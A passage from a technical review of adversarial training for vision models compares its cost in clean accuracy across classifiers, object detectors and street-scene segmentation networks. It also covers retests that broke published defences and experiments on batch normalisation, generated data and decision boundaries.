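| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |

The smallest accuracy loss occurs under the weakest attack. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image would change each by only about 2.3 levels out of 255. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but the dataset has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Its larger loss is consistent with the argument that robust training needs more examples, although the finer distinctions between classes could also explain it.

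Comparisons with proxies need care because a proxy can be much smaller than the robust model. WideResNet-70-16, a popular architecture for robust models, has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, but its proxy is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The most robust model in the ℓ2 group is a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for the proxy. This apparent gain from adversarial training is likely to be an artefact of the proxy, because WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% with standard training and the larger WideResNet-70-16 would probably do at least as well.

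On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the proxies seem to overstate the loss. Bunzel puts the most robust model, with 75.1% clean accuracy, 20.2 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.3%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-100. The usual CIFAR-100 baseline, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75%, so the model's true loss is probably about 6 points. If other proxy matches have the same error, the mean loss of 17.5 points is too high. The direct matches, with mean losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points, are safer to quote.

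Even those figures may slightly understate the loss. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which the baselines mostly lacked. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Bunzel used baselines from the original training recipes rather than from later, improved ones.

Individual results also vary widely around the means, ranging on ImageNet from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy and those from 2024 average 77.4%, but the newer models also use better architectures, so the rise does not prove that adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy by less.

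### Object detectors

Detectors have lost more accuracy. Li and colleagues trained two, SSD and Faster R-CNN, on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, including cars, buses, bicycles and people. SSD is an early detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, here from images of 300 by 300 pixels. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies and refines them, here at 1000 by 600 pixels. The attack was PGD with ε = 8, 20 steps and a step size of 2, chosen because it did the most damage of the four step sizes Li and colleagues tried.

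| Detector and training | Clean AP50 | Clean accuracy loss | AP50 under attack on the classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, standard | 76.2 | – | 1.3 |
| SSD, adversarial | 54.8 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| SSD, adversarial with robust backbone | 58.2 | 18.0 | 25.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 80.4 | – | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 58.5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial with robust backbone | 69.7 | 10.7 | 32.2 |

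Plain adversarial training cut each detector's clean score by more than a quarter, and the trained detectors still found few objects under attack. Two specialised methods, MTD and CWAT, did no better. MTD attacks either the classification loss or the box-position loss, whichever does more harm, and CWAT balances the attack across classes so that common objects do not dominate. In the same tests, both scored within 2 points of plain adversarial training on clean images and under the classification attack. The attacks in these tests used gradients through the whole detector, so they were adapted to each model.

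### Starting from a robust backbone

All the weaker results in the table share a starting point, a backbone that engineers had pre-trained on ordinary images. Adversarial training then had to make the backbone robust using only the 16,551 training images of PASCAL VOC. Li and colleagues moved most of that work to the much larger ImageNet. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Take a ResNet-50 backbone that other researchers have already trained adversarially to classify ImageNet photographs, and attach the usual detection modules.
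2. Train the whole detector adversarially on the detection images, using a cheap method called FreeAT.
3. Update the backbone at a tenth of the learning rate of the other modules, with the AdamW optimiser, so that it keeps the robust features it already has.

FreeAT saves time by using the pixel gradients that standard training discards. A single backward pass can compute these along with the weight gradients. FreeAT trains on each batch four times in a row, each time using one backward pass both to update the weights and to strengthen the perturbation. It makes a quarter as many passes over the dataset, so it needs about as much computation as standard training. Ten-step PGD training needed many times more computation and produced a detector with almost the same accuracy, with an AP50 of 68.9 on clean images and 32.4 under attack.

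To separate the effects of the three steps, Li and colleagues changed them one at a time on Faster R-CNN. With an ordinary ImageNet backbone, the older SGD optimiser and a full learning rate, the clean score was 44.6 and the attacked score 15.7. (The 58.5 in the table comes from a stronger starting point, the backbone of an ordinary detector that had already been trained.) Changing only the backbone, to the robust one, raised the scores to 64.7 and 29.0. Switching the optimiser to AdamW at the full learning rate undid most of this gain, lowering the scores to 54.2 and 21.2, presumably because fine-tuning overwrote the robust features. Training the backbone at a tenth of that rate gave the final scores of 69.7 and 32.2, while freezing it gave 64.5 and 30.0.

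Longer training does not make up for the lack of a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues trained from an ordinary backbone for ten times as long, robustness levelled off well below the recipe's result. Pre-training a robust backbone takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but many robust backbones are already publicly available.

Even with a fixed dataset, architecture and attack, the clean accuracy loss varies with the number of times each batch is shown during training. Showing each batch twice instead of four times gives the perturbation less time to grow. The detector then scored 75.7 on clean images, a loss of 4.7 points, and 25.7 under attack. Both scores were higher than those from adversarial training that started from an ordinary backbone. Showing each batch six times lowered both scores compared with four, so the extra loss of clean accuracy brought no gain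 in robustness.

The same recipe helped on COCO, which has 118,287 training images and 80 classes. Li and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 4 and tested two newer designs, FCOS and DN-DETR, alongside Faster R-CNN. Clean AP50 after standard training was between 60.9 and 62.2 for all three detectors. Adversarial training lowered it by 17 to 25 points when it started from an ordinary backbone and by 13 to 14 when it started from a robust one. The three designs work quite differently, yet with the same robust backbone their scores under the classification attack were within 3 points of one another. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised Faster R-CNN's score from 49.3 to 55.4 on clean images and from 25.5 to 32.4 under attack. Some of the clean gain probably comes from the better architecture, which would also help a detector given standard training.

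The COCO scores are also a rough check on the prediction that distant objects, which cover few pixels, lose more accuracy. The prediction holds for the share of AP lost but not for the number of points. With the robust backbone, the three detectors lost 36 to 38% of their clean AP on small objects and 20 to 25% on large ones. Large objects lost more points because they started from a much higher score. For Faster R-CNN, AP fell from 24.3 to 15.0 on small objects and from 52.6 to 40.7 on large ones. Under attack, AP on small objects was only 5 to 6.

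### RobustDet and the size of a step

RobustDet, a defence introduced in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022), seemed to avoid almost all of this loss of accuracy. The paper argues that clean and adversarial images make conflicting demands on a detector. The researchers briefly trained an adversarially trained detector further on one kind of image and measured its loss on the other. The loss rose for most images, and training on adversarial images harmed performance on clean images more than the reverse. In the first few layers, the two kinds of image sometimes pushed the weights in opposite directions.

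RobustDet is designed to remove the conflict by using different weights for different images. A small network, the discriminator, first checks the image for signs of a perturbation and outputs a set of proportions. Each convolution layer holds several sets of weights and mixes them in those proportions. The resulting detector should therefore be nearly ordinary for a clean image and robust for an attacked one. Because an attacker could also target the discriminator, Dong and colleagues trained it to produce clearly different outputs for clean and attacked images.

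On PASCAL VOC, RobustDet had a reported clean score of 75.4, against 77.5 for standard training, and scored 41.5 under the classification attack. MTD scored 48.0 and 29.1. RobustDet also remained robust to PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps and to two attacks designed for detectors. On COCO, RobustDet lost more clean accuracy, 5.3 points, compared with 17.8 for MTD.

Li and colleagues call this defence AARD. Its score under attack fell to 0.7 when they cut the PGD step size from 8 to 2. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, the first step takes every pixel value to the edge of the budget, and later steps can only hold it there or move it back by the full 8. Adding more of these steps does not make the search finer, which is why varying their number had revealed nothing. With a step of 2, the perturbation grows gradually. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations,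 so several small updates could go undetected. The detector then presumably kept using its weights for clean images, which have no protection against attacks.

Li and colleagues ran the attack on the released code and model for the basic version of RobustDet, so a reimplementation error cannot explain the result. A fuller version, which also learns to reconstruct the clean image, reportedly scored 45.9 under attack, but it depends on the same discriminator.

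*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, August 2026) still uses the original scores to rank RobustDet above MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images, and does not mention the retest.

### Segmentation of street scenes

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) reports that plain adversarial training, with adversarial examples making up half of each batch, lowered the clean mIoU of PSPNet, a standard segmentation network, from 74.6 to 69.0 on Cityscapes. The paper's own method, DDC-AT, reduced the loss from 5.6 points to 2.9.

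DDC-AT adds two branches to the network during training. One predicts which clean pixels would change class under attack, and the other learns to label those pixels. The main branch handles the remaining clean pixels and all the attacked ones. As training makes the fragile pixels more stable, they move to the main branch, which is the only one used after training. Under a six-step attack similar to PGD, the network scored 28.7 with DDC-AT, 25.8 with plain adversarial training and 2.1 with standard training. On PASCAL VOC, Xu and colleagues also tried 10 and 20 steps and saw little further change, which suggested that the attack had already reached its full strength.

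The attack was weak because it maximised the sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses. This is the usual choice for segmentation attacks, which have to change the labels of hundreds of thousands of pixels at once. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows why it works badly. The size of the gradient at a pixel, taken with respect to the correct class's output, is one minus the probability that the network gives that class. A pixel with a probability of 1%, which the network already gets wrong, therefore counts about ten times as much as one with a probability of 90%, so the attack acts mostly on pixels that are already misclassified.

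The SEA attack runs three versions of PGD with other objectives and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Two ignore pixels the model already misclassifies, and one of these also gives rare classes more weight. The third uses a loss whose gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes completely wrong. Each version starts with twice the permitted perturbation budget and then reduces it, which helps the search escape poor local optima. On PASCAL VOC, SEA reduced the mIoU of DDC-AT to 0.1 at ε = 2, a quarter of the budget DDC-AT was meant to withstand.

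Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, repeated the test on Cityscapes with ten attacks at ε = 8 and scored each image by its most damaging attack. They also trained new PSPNet models on adversarial images only. SegPGD, in the table, is a version of PGD designed for segmentation.

| Training of PSPNet | Adversarial share of each batch | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack | Clean pixel accuracy |
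|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 66.3 | 0.0 | 93.1% |
| DDC-AT | half | 63.9 | 0.0 | 92.8% |
| PGD | half | 61.9 | 0.0 | 92.5% |
| SegPGD | half | 59.7 | 0.0 | 91.8% |
| PGD | all | 32.7 | 16.4 | 83.8% |
| SegPGD | all | 31.2 | 20.3 | 83.3% |

(The clean scores are lower than those of Xu and colleagues because Halmosi and colleagues halved the image resolution and did not average predictions over overlapping tiles and mirrored copies.)

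The networks trained on half-adversarial batches lost 2 to 7 points of clean mIoU and gained no protection against attacks. Those trained only on adversarial images gained some protection but lost about half their clean mIoU. Their mIoU fell by more than 33 points, while their pixel accuracy fell by less than 10. Pixel accuracy understates the loss because roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, whereas mIoU gives poles and riders the same weight as the road.

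A loss of this size may not be inevitable. For PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues combined a newer segmentation network, UPerNet, with a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone and trained it on adversarial images made with five PGD steps at ε = 4. Its clean mIoU was 75.2 or 75.9, depending on the table in the paper, against 77.2 for standard training. SEA reduced it to 64.9 at ε = 4 and 34.6 at ε = 8. Judging by SEA, the loss of 1 to 2 points is not due to a weak test. The loss also depends on the architecture. With the same recipe, PSPNet reached a clean mIoU of 68.9, about 8 points below the score that Xu and colleagues reported for standard training.

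UPerNet matched the robust backbone's results from an ordinary backbone, but took six times as much training. It reached 73.1 mIoU on clean images and 28.2 at ε = 8 after 50 passes over the data, and 75.5 and 35.1 after 300 passes. In the detectors of Li and colleagues, by contrast, longer training did not close the gap. When UPerNet was trained from the ordinary backbone for 50 passes with only two PGD steps, it lost no clean accuracy, scoring 77.4, but its score at ε = 4 was 0.1.

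Halmosi and colleagues accept that the UPerNet models are the most robust they tested, but object to the way mIoU is usually calculated. The standard formula pools the pixels of each class over the whole test set before calculating IoU. Suppose one image contains a bird of 90,000 pixels, which the network finds exactly, and another contains a bird of 1,000 pixels, which it misses. The pooled IoU for birds is 90,000/91,000, or 99%, whereas the average over the two images is 50%. When they averaged image by image, the smaller UPerNet model scored 74.1 on clean images and 13.2 under attack, whereas its pooled score under attack was 32.8. The attacks had often erased small objects and left large ones in place.

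In driving images, small objects are often pedestrians or cyclists who are still far enough away to avoid. The UPerNet result also comes from everyday photographs. Neither group trained a Cityscapes model from a robust backbone, so it is unknown how much of the 33-point loss on street scenes the better training recipe would eliminate.

### Leaving the detector unchanged

Another way to protect clean accuracy is to leave the perception networks as they are and add an alarm. Chen and colleagues run two ordinary networks on each image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines their pixels, and check whether they agree. An object counts as a match if both networks detect it in the same place and give it the same label. If the first network detects ten objects, the second detects eight, and seven match, the consistency score is 2 × 7/(10 + 8), or 0.78. A score below a chosen threshold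 raises the alarm.

The test used 1,000 images from BDD100K, a large and varied collection of driving scenes, and attacked them with 40-step PGD at ε = 16. Attacking one network usually harmed the other as well, but the two then made different mistakes. For the best pairs of networks, the area under the ROC curve was 99.9%, meaning that a random attacked image had a 99.9% chance of getting a lower consistency score than a random clean one.

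Chen and colleagues also adapted the attack to their defence, which the original tests of RobustDet had not done successfully. The adapted attack is designed to fool both networks and make their outputs agree. For one pair of networks, attacked images had a consistency score of 0.52, compared with 0.1 or less when the attack targeted a single network and 0.91 for clean images. The defence still detected attacked images well, with an area under the curve of about 95%. However, the attack measured agreement using the networks' raw proposals rather than their final boxes, and Chen and colleagues say the attack could be improved.

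This design leaves the networks unchanged, so clean mAP cannot fall, but it can raise false alarms. A car whose six cameras together record about 260,000 images an hour would raise 2,600 false alarms an hour if the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. The alarm also cannot replace a detector that works under attack, because the adapted attack reduced the two networks to mAP scores of 1.2 and 2.7. After a correct alarm, the car would still lack a reliable list of objects, though it could slow down or rely on another sensor.

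### Losses on driving images

For comparison with their alarm, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the core of RobustDet inside Faster R-CNN and trained it on BDD100K. This is one of the few direct measurements of a robust detector on road images. Clean mAP fell from 30.2 to 19.8, a loss of 10.4 points, or about a third, whereas the original RobustDet paper reported a loss of only 2.1 points on PASCAL VOC. Under attack at ε = 16, mAP rose from 0.18 to 6.2. Chen and colleagues think better training settings would improve both of their scores, so the 10.4 points may overstate the accuracy lost to the method on driving data.

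The loss hardly varied with object size, at 35% of AP for small and medium objects and 33% for large ones. The COCO detectors, by contrast, lost a clearly larger share on small objects. The two experiments differ in dataset, defence and training, so the relation between distance and clean accuracy loss remains unsettled.

In their tests, the ordinary detector's mAP under attack was 25.4 at ε = 2, 18.7 at ε = 4 and 4.2 at ε = 8. The robust detector scored 19.8 even with no attack. Against perturbations of 2 levels or fewer, a car would therefore be better off with the ordinary detector, and at 4 levels the robust one could score at most about a point higher. Adversarial training of this quality could be worthwhile only against stronger perturbations, from an attacker who can edit the camera signal.

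These scores do not predict how a network trained on faint, image-wide perturbations would respond to a patch or an object, which an attacker who cannot edit the signal has to use. They also do not measure how much a lost point matters on the road. In COCO-style scoring, mAP falls when a detector misses a cyclist and also when it draws a slightly loose box around a parked van. Each image is scored separately, so missing a pedestrian in one frame lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the detector finds them in the next, although a tracking system could bridge a one-frame gap. The comparisons also cannot identify the cause of a loss, because adversarial training changes the inputs, the strength of the training signal and the demands on the network's capacity all at once.

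## Experiments that isolate the cause of the loss

To find out why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, researchers have to change one factor, such as how a network normalises its features or how many images it trains on, and hold the rest fixed. The most studied possible cause is a mismatch between clean and adversarial images.

### Batch normalisation and AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) argued that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so a network trained on one does worse on the other. As a first check, they trained classifiers on adversarial ImageNet photographs and then finished the training on clean ones. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, scored 81.7% on clean images after standard training, 78.2% after purely adversarial training, and 81.5% when adversarial training was followed by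 clean training. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.8% with the combined training, slightly above its 84.5% with standard training. These results fit the explanation that the distributions differ, but the recovery would also occur if the clean images overwrote what the network had learned from the adversarial ones.

Their main experiment concerns batch normalisation, a standard layer in convolutional networks. For each feature channel, the layer subtracts the mean μ of the current batch, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned offset β:

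$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

At test time, batch normalization uses running averages of μ and σ from training. Suppose a channel averages 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Before the layer applies its scale and offset, clean features then average −0.71 and adversarial ones 0.71, whereas separate statistics would centre both on zero. Xie and colleagues believed that mixing the statistics harmed training.

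AdvProp gives adversarial images an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers, while clean and adversarial images share all other weights. For each batch, the trainer creates adversarial images by attacking the network through the auxiliary layers. Clean images pass through the main batch normalisation layers and adversarial images through the auxiliary ones, and the trainer updates the weights to lower the sum of the two losses. After training, the network no longer uses the auxiliary layers.

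The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet for four sizes of ResNet, an older convolutional network. The attack was PGD with five steps at a budget of 4.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Clean and adversarial images, shared layers | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

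Changing only the normalisation layers turned a loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. In EfficientNets, the change helped less in larger networks. AdvProp beat shared layers by 0.9 points on the smallest network but by only 0.1 on EfficientNet-B7, where even shared layers beat standard training by 0.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can represent clean and adversarial images in similar ways.

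Xie and colleagues also used weak attacks, training mostly with budgets of 1 to 4, whereas the earlier ImageNet studies that always found a loss had used 16. The smallest EfficientNet did best at a budget of 1, scoring 77.6%, compared with 77.1% at a budget of 4.

### Det-AdvProp, step by step

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, adapted AdvProp to object detectors. They first tried simply starting from a backbone that AdvProp had trained. It classified ImageNet photographs 0.6 points better than an ordinary backbone, but after standard fine-tuning on COCO the advantage had gone, on both clean and corrupted images. (The robust backbones of Li and colleagues kept their advantage, but there the fine-tuning was itself adversarial.) Chen and colleagues therefore moved the adversarial examples into the fine-tuning stage. Det-AdvProp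 repeats four steps for each batch:

1. Attack the classification loss through the auxiliary layers, using FGSM from a random start to change each pixel value by at most 1 level out of 255.
2. Make a second altered copy of each image by attacking the box-position loss in the same way.
3. Compute the total detection loss on both copies and keep the copy with the higher loss.
4. Run the clean images through the main layers and the chosen copies through the auxiliary layers, add the two losses, and update the weights.

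Attacking the total loss would be simpler, but the same change to a pixel can raise one of its two parts and lower the other. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the classification loss at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the box loss at a rate of 0.4. An attack on the sum darkens the pixel, which makes the object easier to classify. With two separate copies, each attack targets only one loss, and step 3 selects the more harmful attack. MTD, one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, follows the same rule.

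Chen and colleagues trained six sizes of EfficientDet, from D0 to D5, with Det-AdvProp. Clean mAP on COCO rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points. On copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur and snow, it rose by 0.8 to 3.8 points. On PASCAL VOC, without retraining, it rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The largest gain on each test came from detectors they fine-tuned further with AutoAugment, a set of image transformations chosen by an automated search. With Det-AdvProp alone, the gains were at most 0.8 points on clean COCO, 2.7 on corrupted COCO and 0.8 on PASCAL VOC.

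Det-AdvProp needs about three times as much computation as standard training, and the extra computation alone could explain a gain in accuracy. Tripling the length of standard training raised the clean mAP of D3 from 46.8 to 47.0, while Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6. Extra computation therefore accounts for about a quarter of Det-AdvProp's gain.

The next table compares variants of the method by clean mAP. The variant in the last row uses one auxiliary set of layers for classification attacks and another for box attacks, making three sets in total.

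| Training | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Attack on the classification loss only | 47.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Attack on the box loss only | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Attack on the total loss | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Det-AdvProp | 47.6 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Three sets of normalisation layers | 46.7 | 49.2 | 51.3 |

The third set of statistics wiped out the entire gain, whereas finer separation should have helped, or at least done no harm, if mixed statistics were the whole problem. Chen and colleagues suspect that two streams of adversarial images constrain the detector too strongly. The variant trains on both altered copies of each image, so clean images probably contribute a third of the loss terms instead of half. The ablation therefore changes two things at once. A third set is not harmful in itself, since Xie and colleagues raised the smallest EfficientNet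 from 77.6% to 77.9% by adding one that separated ordinary images from those altered by AutoAugment.

At the same budget of 1, conventional adversarial training lowered clean mAP by 2.2 points on D1 and 1.5 on D3. Even a perturbation of one brightness level can therefore cause a loss. Det-AdvProp also lowered clean mAP on D0 by 0.3 points when it used an untargeted attack, and Chen and colleagues switched to a milder, targeted attack for the three smallest detectors.

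### Robustness of the deployed branch

Both methods aim to improve accuracy on clean and naturally degraded images. Chen and colleagues report no scores under adversarial attack. Those scores would matter because the deployed network lacks the layers that processed adversarial images during training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and measured the robustness of both branches. With the main layers, which are the ones deployed, the network scored 94.9% on clean images and 0.1% under AutoAttack. With the auxiliary layers, it scored 82.8% and 46.2%. Compared with a network given standard training, which scored 94.0% on clean images, the main branch gains about a point of clean accuracy but has almost no protection against attack. The auxiliary branch is robust but loses about 11 points,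 as a conventional robust model would.

AdvProp trains two models that share most of their weights, and the user keeps the one that is not robust. It therefore does not show that a model can be robust without losing clean accuracy. Det-AdvProp does improve detection under noise and snow, but those gains are little evidence of how its detectors would perform against an attacker.

### Separate statistics or separate parameters

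A second set of batch normalisation layers adds both separate statistics, μ and σ, and separate learned parameters, γ and β. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) tested the two effects separately by training a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs. When both statistics and parameters were shared, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. With shared statistics and separate parameters, it matched that of AdvProp's robust branch, at more than 34%. They also tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute statistics from one image at a time and so cannot mix clean and adversarial images. Networks with these layers had the same problem when all parameters were shared, and separate parameters fixed it.

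Zhang and colleagues also ran the complementary test, with separate statistics and shared parameters. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Branch tested | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | only one | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Statistics and parameters | clean | 94.9% | 0.1% |
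| Statistics and parameters | adversarial | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| Parameters only | clean | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Parameters only | adversarial | 81.9% | 44.6% |
| Statistics only | clean | 89.2% | 43.0% |
| Statistics only | adversarial | 85.5% | 43.0% |

Separate parameters raised clean accuracy from 88.1% to 94.7%, nearly as much as full separation did, while separate statistics raised it only to 89.2%. This suggests that mixed statistics explain about one point of the lost clean accuracy. They matter more for robustness. The network with separate statistics and shared parameters reached 89.2% clean accuracy and 43.0% robust accuracy in the same branch, arguably the best compromise in the table. Under a stronger attack, AutoAttack at ε = 16, that branch's accuracy was 0.0%.

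The original evidence for a large mismatch, an earlier study's plots showing that the statistics in the two sets of layers were far apart, was also flawed. The features that reach a layer depend on the γ and β of the layers before it, so the statistics would differ even if both sets processed identical images. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics with the same parameters for both kinds of image, the gap nearly vanished. They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, 16 levels. Both shifted the statistics of a standard network by a similar amount, but its accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and zero under the attack.

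These measurements rule out a large shift in the mean and variance of each feature, but not every distribution shift. In the two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack reverses the link between the weak features and the label. Because both classes are equally common, the attack leaves the overall mean and variance of every feature unchanged. Batch statistics therefore could not detect this shift, even though it is the one that lowers clean accuracy.

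Zhang and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness are conflicting tasks and that the network needs some separate parameters for each. In support, they shared all the normalisation layers at ε = 16 and duplicated only the final classification layer. One output then scored 91.4% on clean images and 1.3% under AutoAttack, while the other scored 60.7% and 16.5%. A penalty can also reduce the conflict without duplicating any layers. When they penalised differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the altered image, as TRADES does, a fully shared network scored 68.9% on clean images and 23.6% under attack, compared with 61.8% and 22.5% for AdvProp's robust branch.

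### Networks without batch normalisation

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use layer normalisation, which does not depend on batch statistics. A mismatch in those statistics therefore cannot affect them, and any loss of clean accuracy must have another cause. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a transformer on clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs with all parameters shared, it scored 82.4% on clean images, slightly below the 82.6% of standard training, and had no robustness at a budget of 4. They then used separate classification tokens for clean and adversarial images and shared all other parameters. The token is a learned vector of 768 numbers that the network processes alongside the patches. With the clean token, the network scored 83.6% on clean images and 0.01% under attack. With the adversarial token, it scored 77.7% and 49.9%. Changing 768 of the network's 86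 million parameters was thus enough to switch it between accurate and robust behaviour.

Averaging the two tokens gives a single network with intermediate clean and robust accuracy. A manufacturer could in principle choose a point between the extremes after training, but the intermediate settings still trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, improved a transformer's clean accuracy without duplicating any parameters. Their attack perturbs images at three scales, shifting blocks of 32 by 32 pixels by up to 120 levels, blocks of 16 by 16 by up to 60, and single pixels by up to 6. The coarse changes resemble uneven lighting, so they can be large without hiding the object. Training with this attack raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 79.9% to 81.7%, while training with an ordinary pixel attack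 raised it to 80.4%. Random perturbations with the same block structure raised it to only 80.1%, so most of the gain depends on choosing the perturbations adversarially.

The gain also depended on dropout. Trainers usually apply dropout to the clean images and switch it off for the adversarial ones, so the clean images update only parts of the network while the adversarial images update all of it. Herrmann and colleagues instead switched off the same parts for both. When they didn't, the pyramid attack lowered clean accuracy to 79.4% and the pixel attack to 79.3%, both below standard training. The loss here came from a mismatch in how the trainer processed the two kinds of images, and it could be removed without changing the images themselves.

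Part of the broader mismatch explanation still holds. MLP-Mixer, another network without batch normalisation, lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy when trained on pixel attacks and gained 1.0 when trained on pyramid attacks. The form of the perturbation therefore affects clean accuracy, which gives some support to training on more plausible changes, including on-manifold adversarial examples. However, Herrmann and colleagues did not consider adversarial robustness, so the gain in clean accuracy may again have come without protection against attacks.

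Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy even when the perturbation is not tailored to each image. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) uses one multi-scale pattern for the whole dataset and updates it with gradients already computed during training. In one setting, this raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and took 27 hours, compared with 0.6 points and 37 hours for a one-step attack on each image. In another setting, with a baseline near 80%, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Results like these suggest that adversarial images help mainly by preventing overfitting, so they help less when other augmentation already prevents it.

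### Generated images as extra data

The finite-sample theory predicts that more training data will reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) tested this without collecting new photographs in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then used a standard classifier with 95.7% accuracy to label a million generated images, and adversarially trained a new network on both the real and generated images. The procedure resembles robust self-training, but with generated images in place of unlabelled photographs.

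| Dataset and attack budget | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without and with | Robust accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 1 million | 85.3% → 86.9% | 57.1% → 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 100 million | 85.3% → 88.7% | 57.1% → 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 1 million | 60.9% → 60.5% | 30.0% → 33.5% |
| House numbers, ε = 8 | 1 million | 92.9% → 94.2% | 56.8% → 60.9% |
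| ImageNet, ε = 4 | not stated here | 68.7% → 68.8% | 44.4% → 45.3% |

Robust accuracy rose on every dataset, but clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best network gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy but still scored 7 points below the standard classifier that had labelled its images. It also trained for five times as long as the network that used a million generated images, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. A shortage of data therefore explains part of the loss on CIFAR-10 and possibly little of it elsewhere, at least for data that a generator can supply.

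Gowal and colleagues saw a much larger gain on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 51.6% to 61.0%. For this test they used a generator trained on the full ImageNet, so its images contained information that the small training set lacked. With street scenes, too, a generator trained only on a manufacturer's labelled images can fill gaps between them, but one trained on a larger archive can also add road layouts and weather that those images lack.

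The experiments also tested how good the generated images must be. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy without generated images was 54.4%. Adding extremely blurry images, sampled from a simple Gaussian fit to each class, raised it to 55.4%, and adding diffusion images raised it to 60.7%. Images from the StyleGAN2 generator scored better than the diffusion images on the usual measure of realism but raised robust accuracy only to 58.2%. They were somewhat closer to the training set and so added less that was new. Variety seems to matter at least as much as realism. The comparison covers only robust accuracy, so it does not show which generator best protects clean accuracy.

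### The position of the decision boundary

Adversarial training tends to produce a more complicated decision boundary than standard training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that this happens because the network learns difficult adversarial examples too well, whereas many researchers think it hasn't learned them well enough. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 8, attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, and measured how far each attack moved the network's raw outputs. The outputs moved less on images the network got wrong than on images it got right, which is the opposite of what happened in standard networks tested with random noise.

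Wang and Liu conclude that the boundary lies too close to the images on which the defence fails. Training the network to ignore the perturbation even more completely would not help, because the output has already barely moved. Their remedy adds a penalty that makes the output change in proportion to the perturbation, so that half the perturbation produces half the change:

$$\lVert h(x+\alpha\Delta) - h(x)\rVert = \alpha\,\lVert h(x+\Delta) - h(x)\rVert, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

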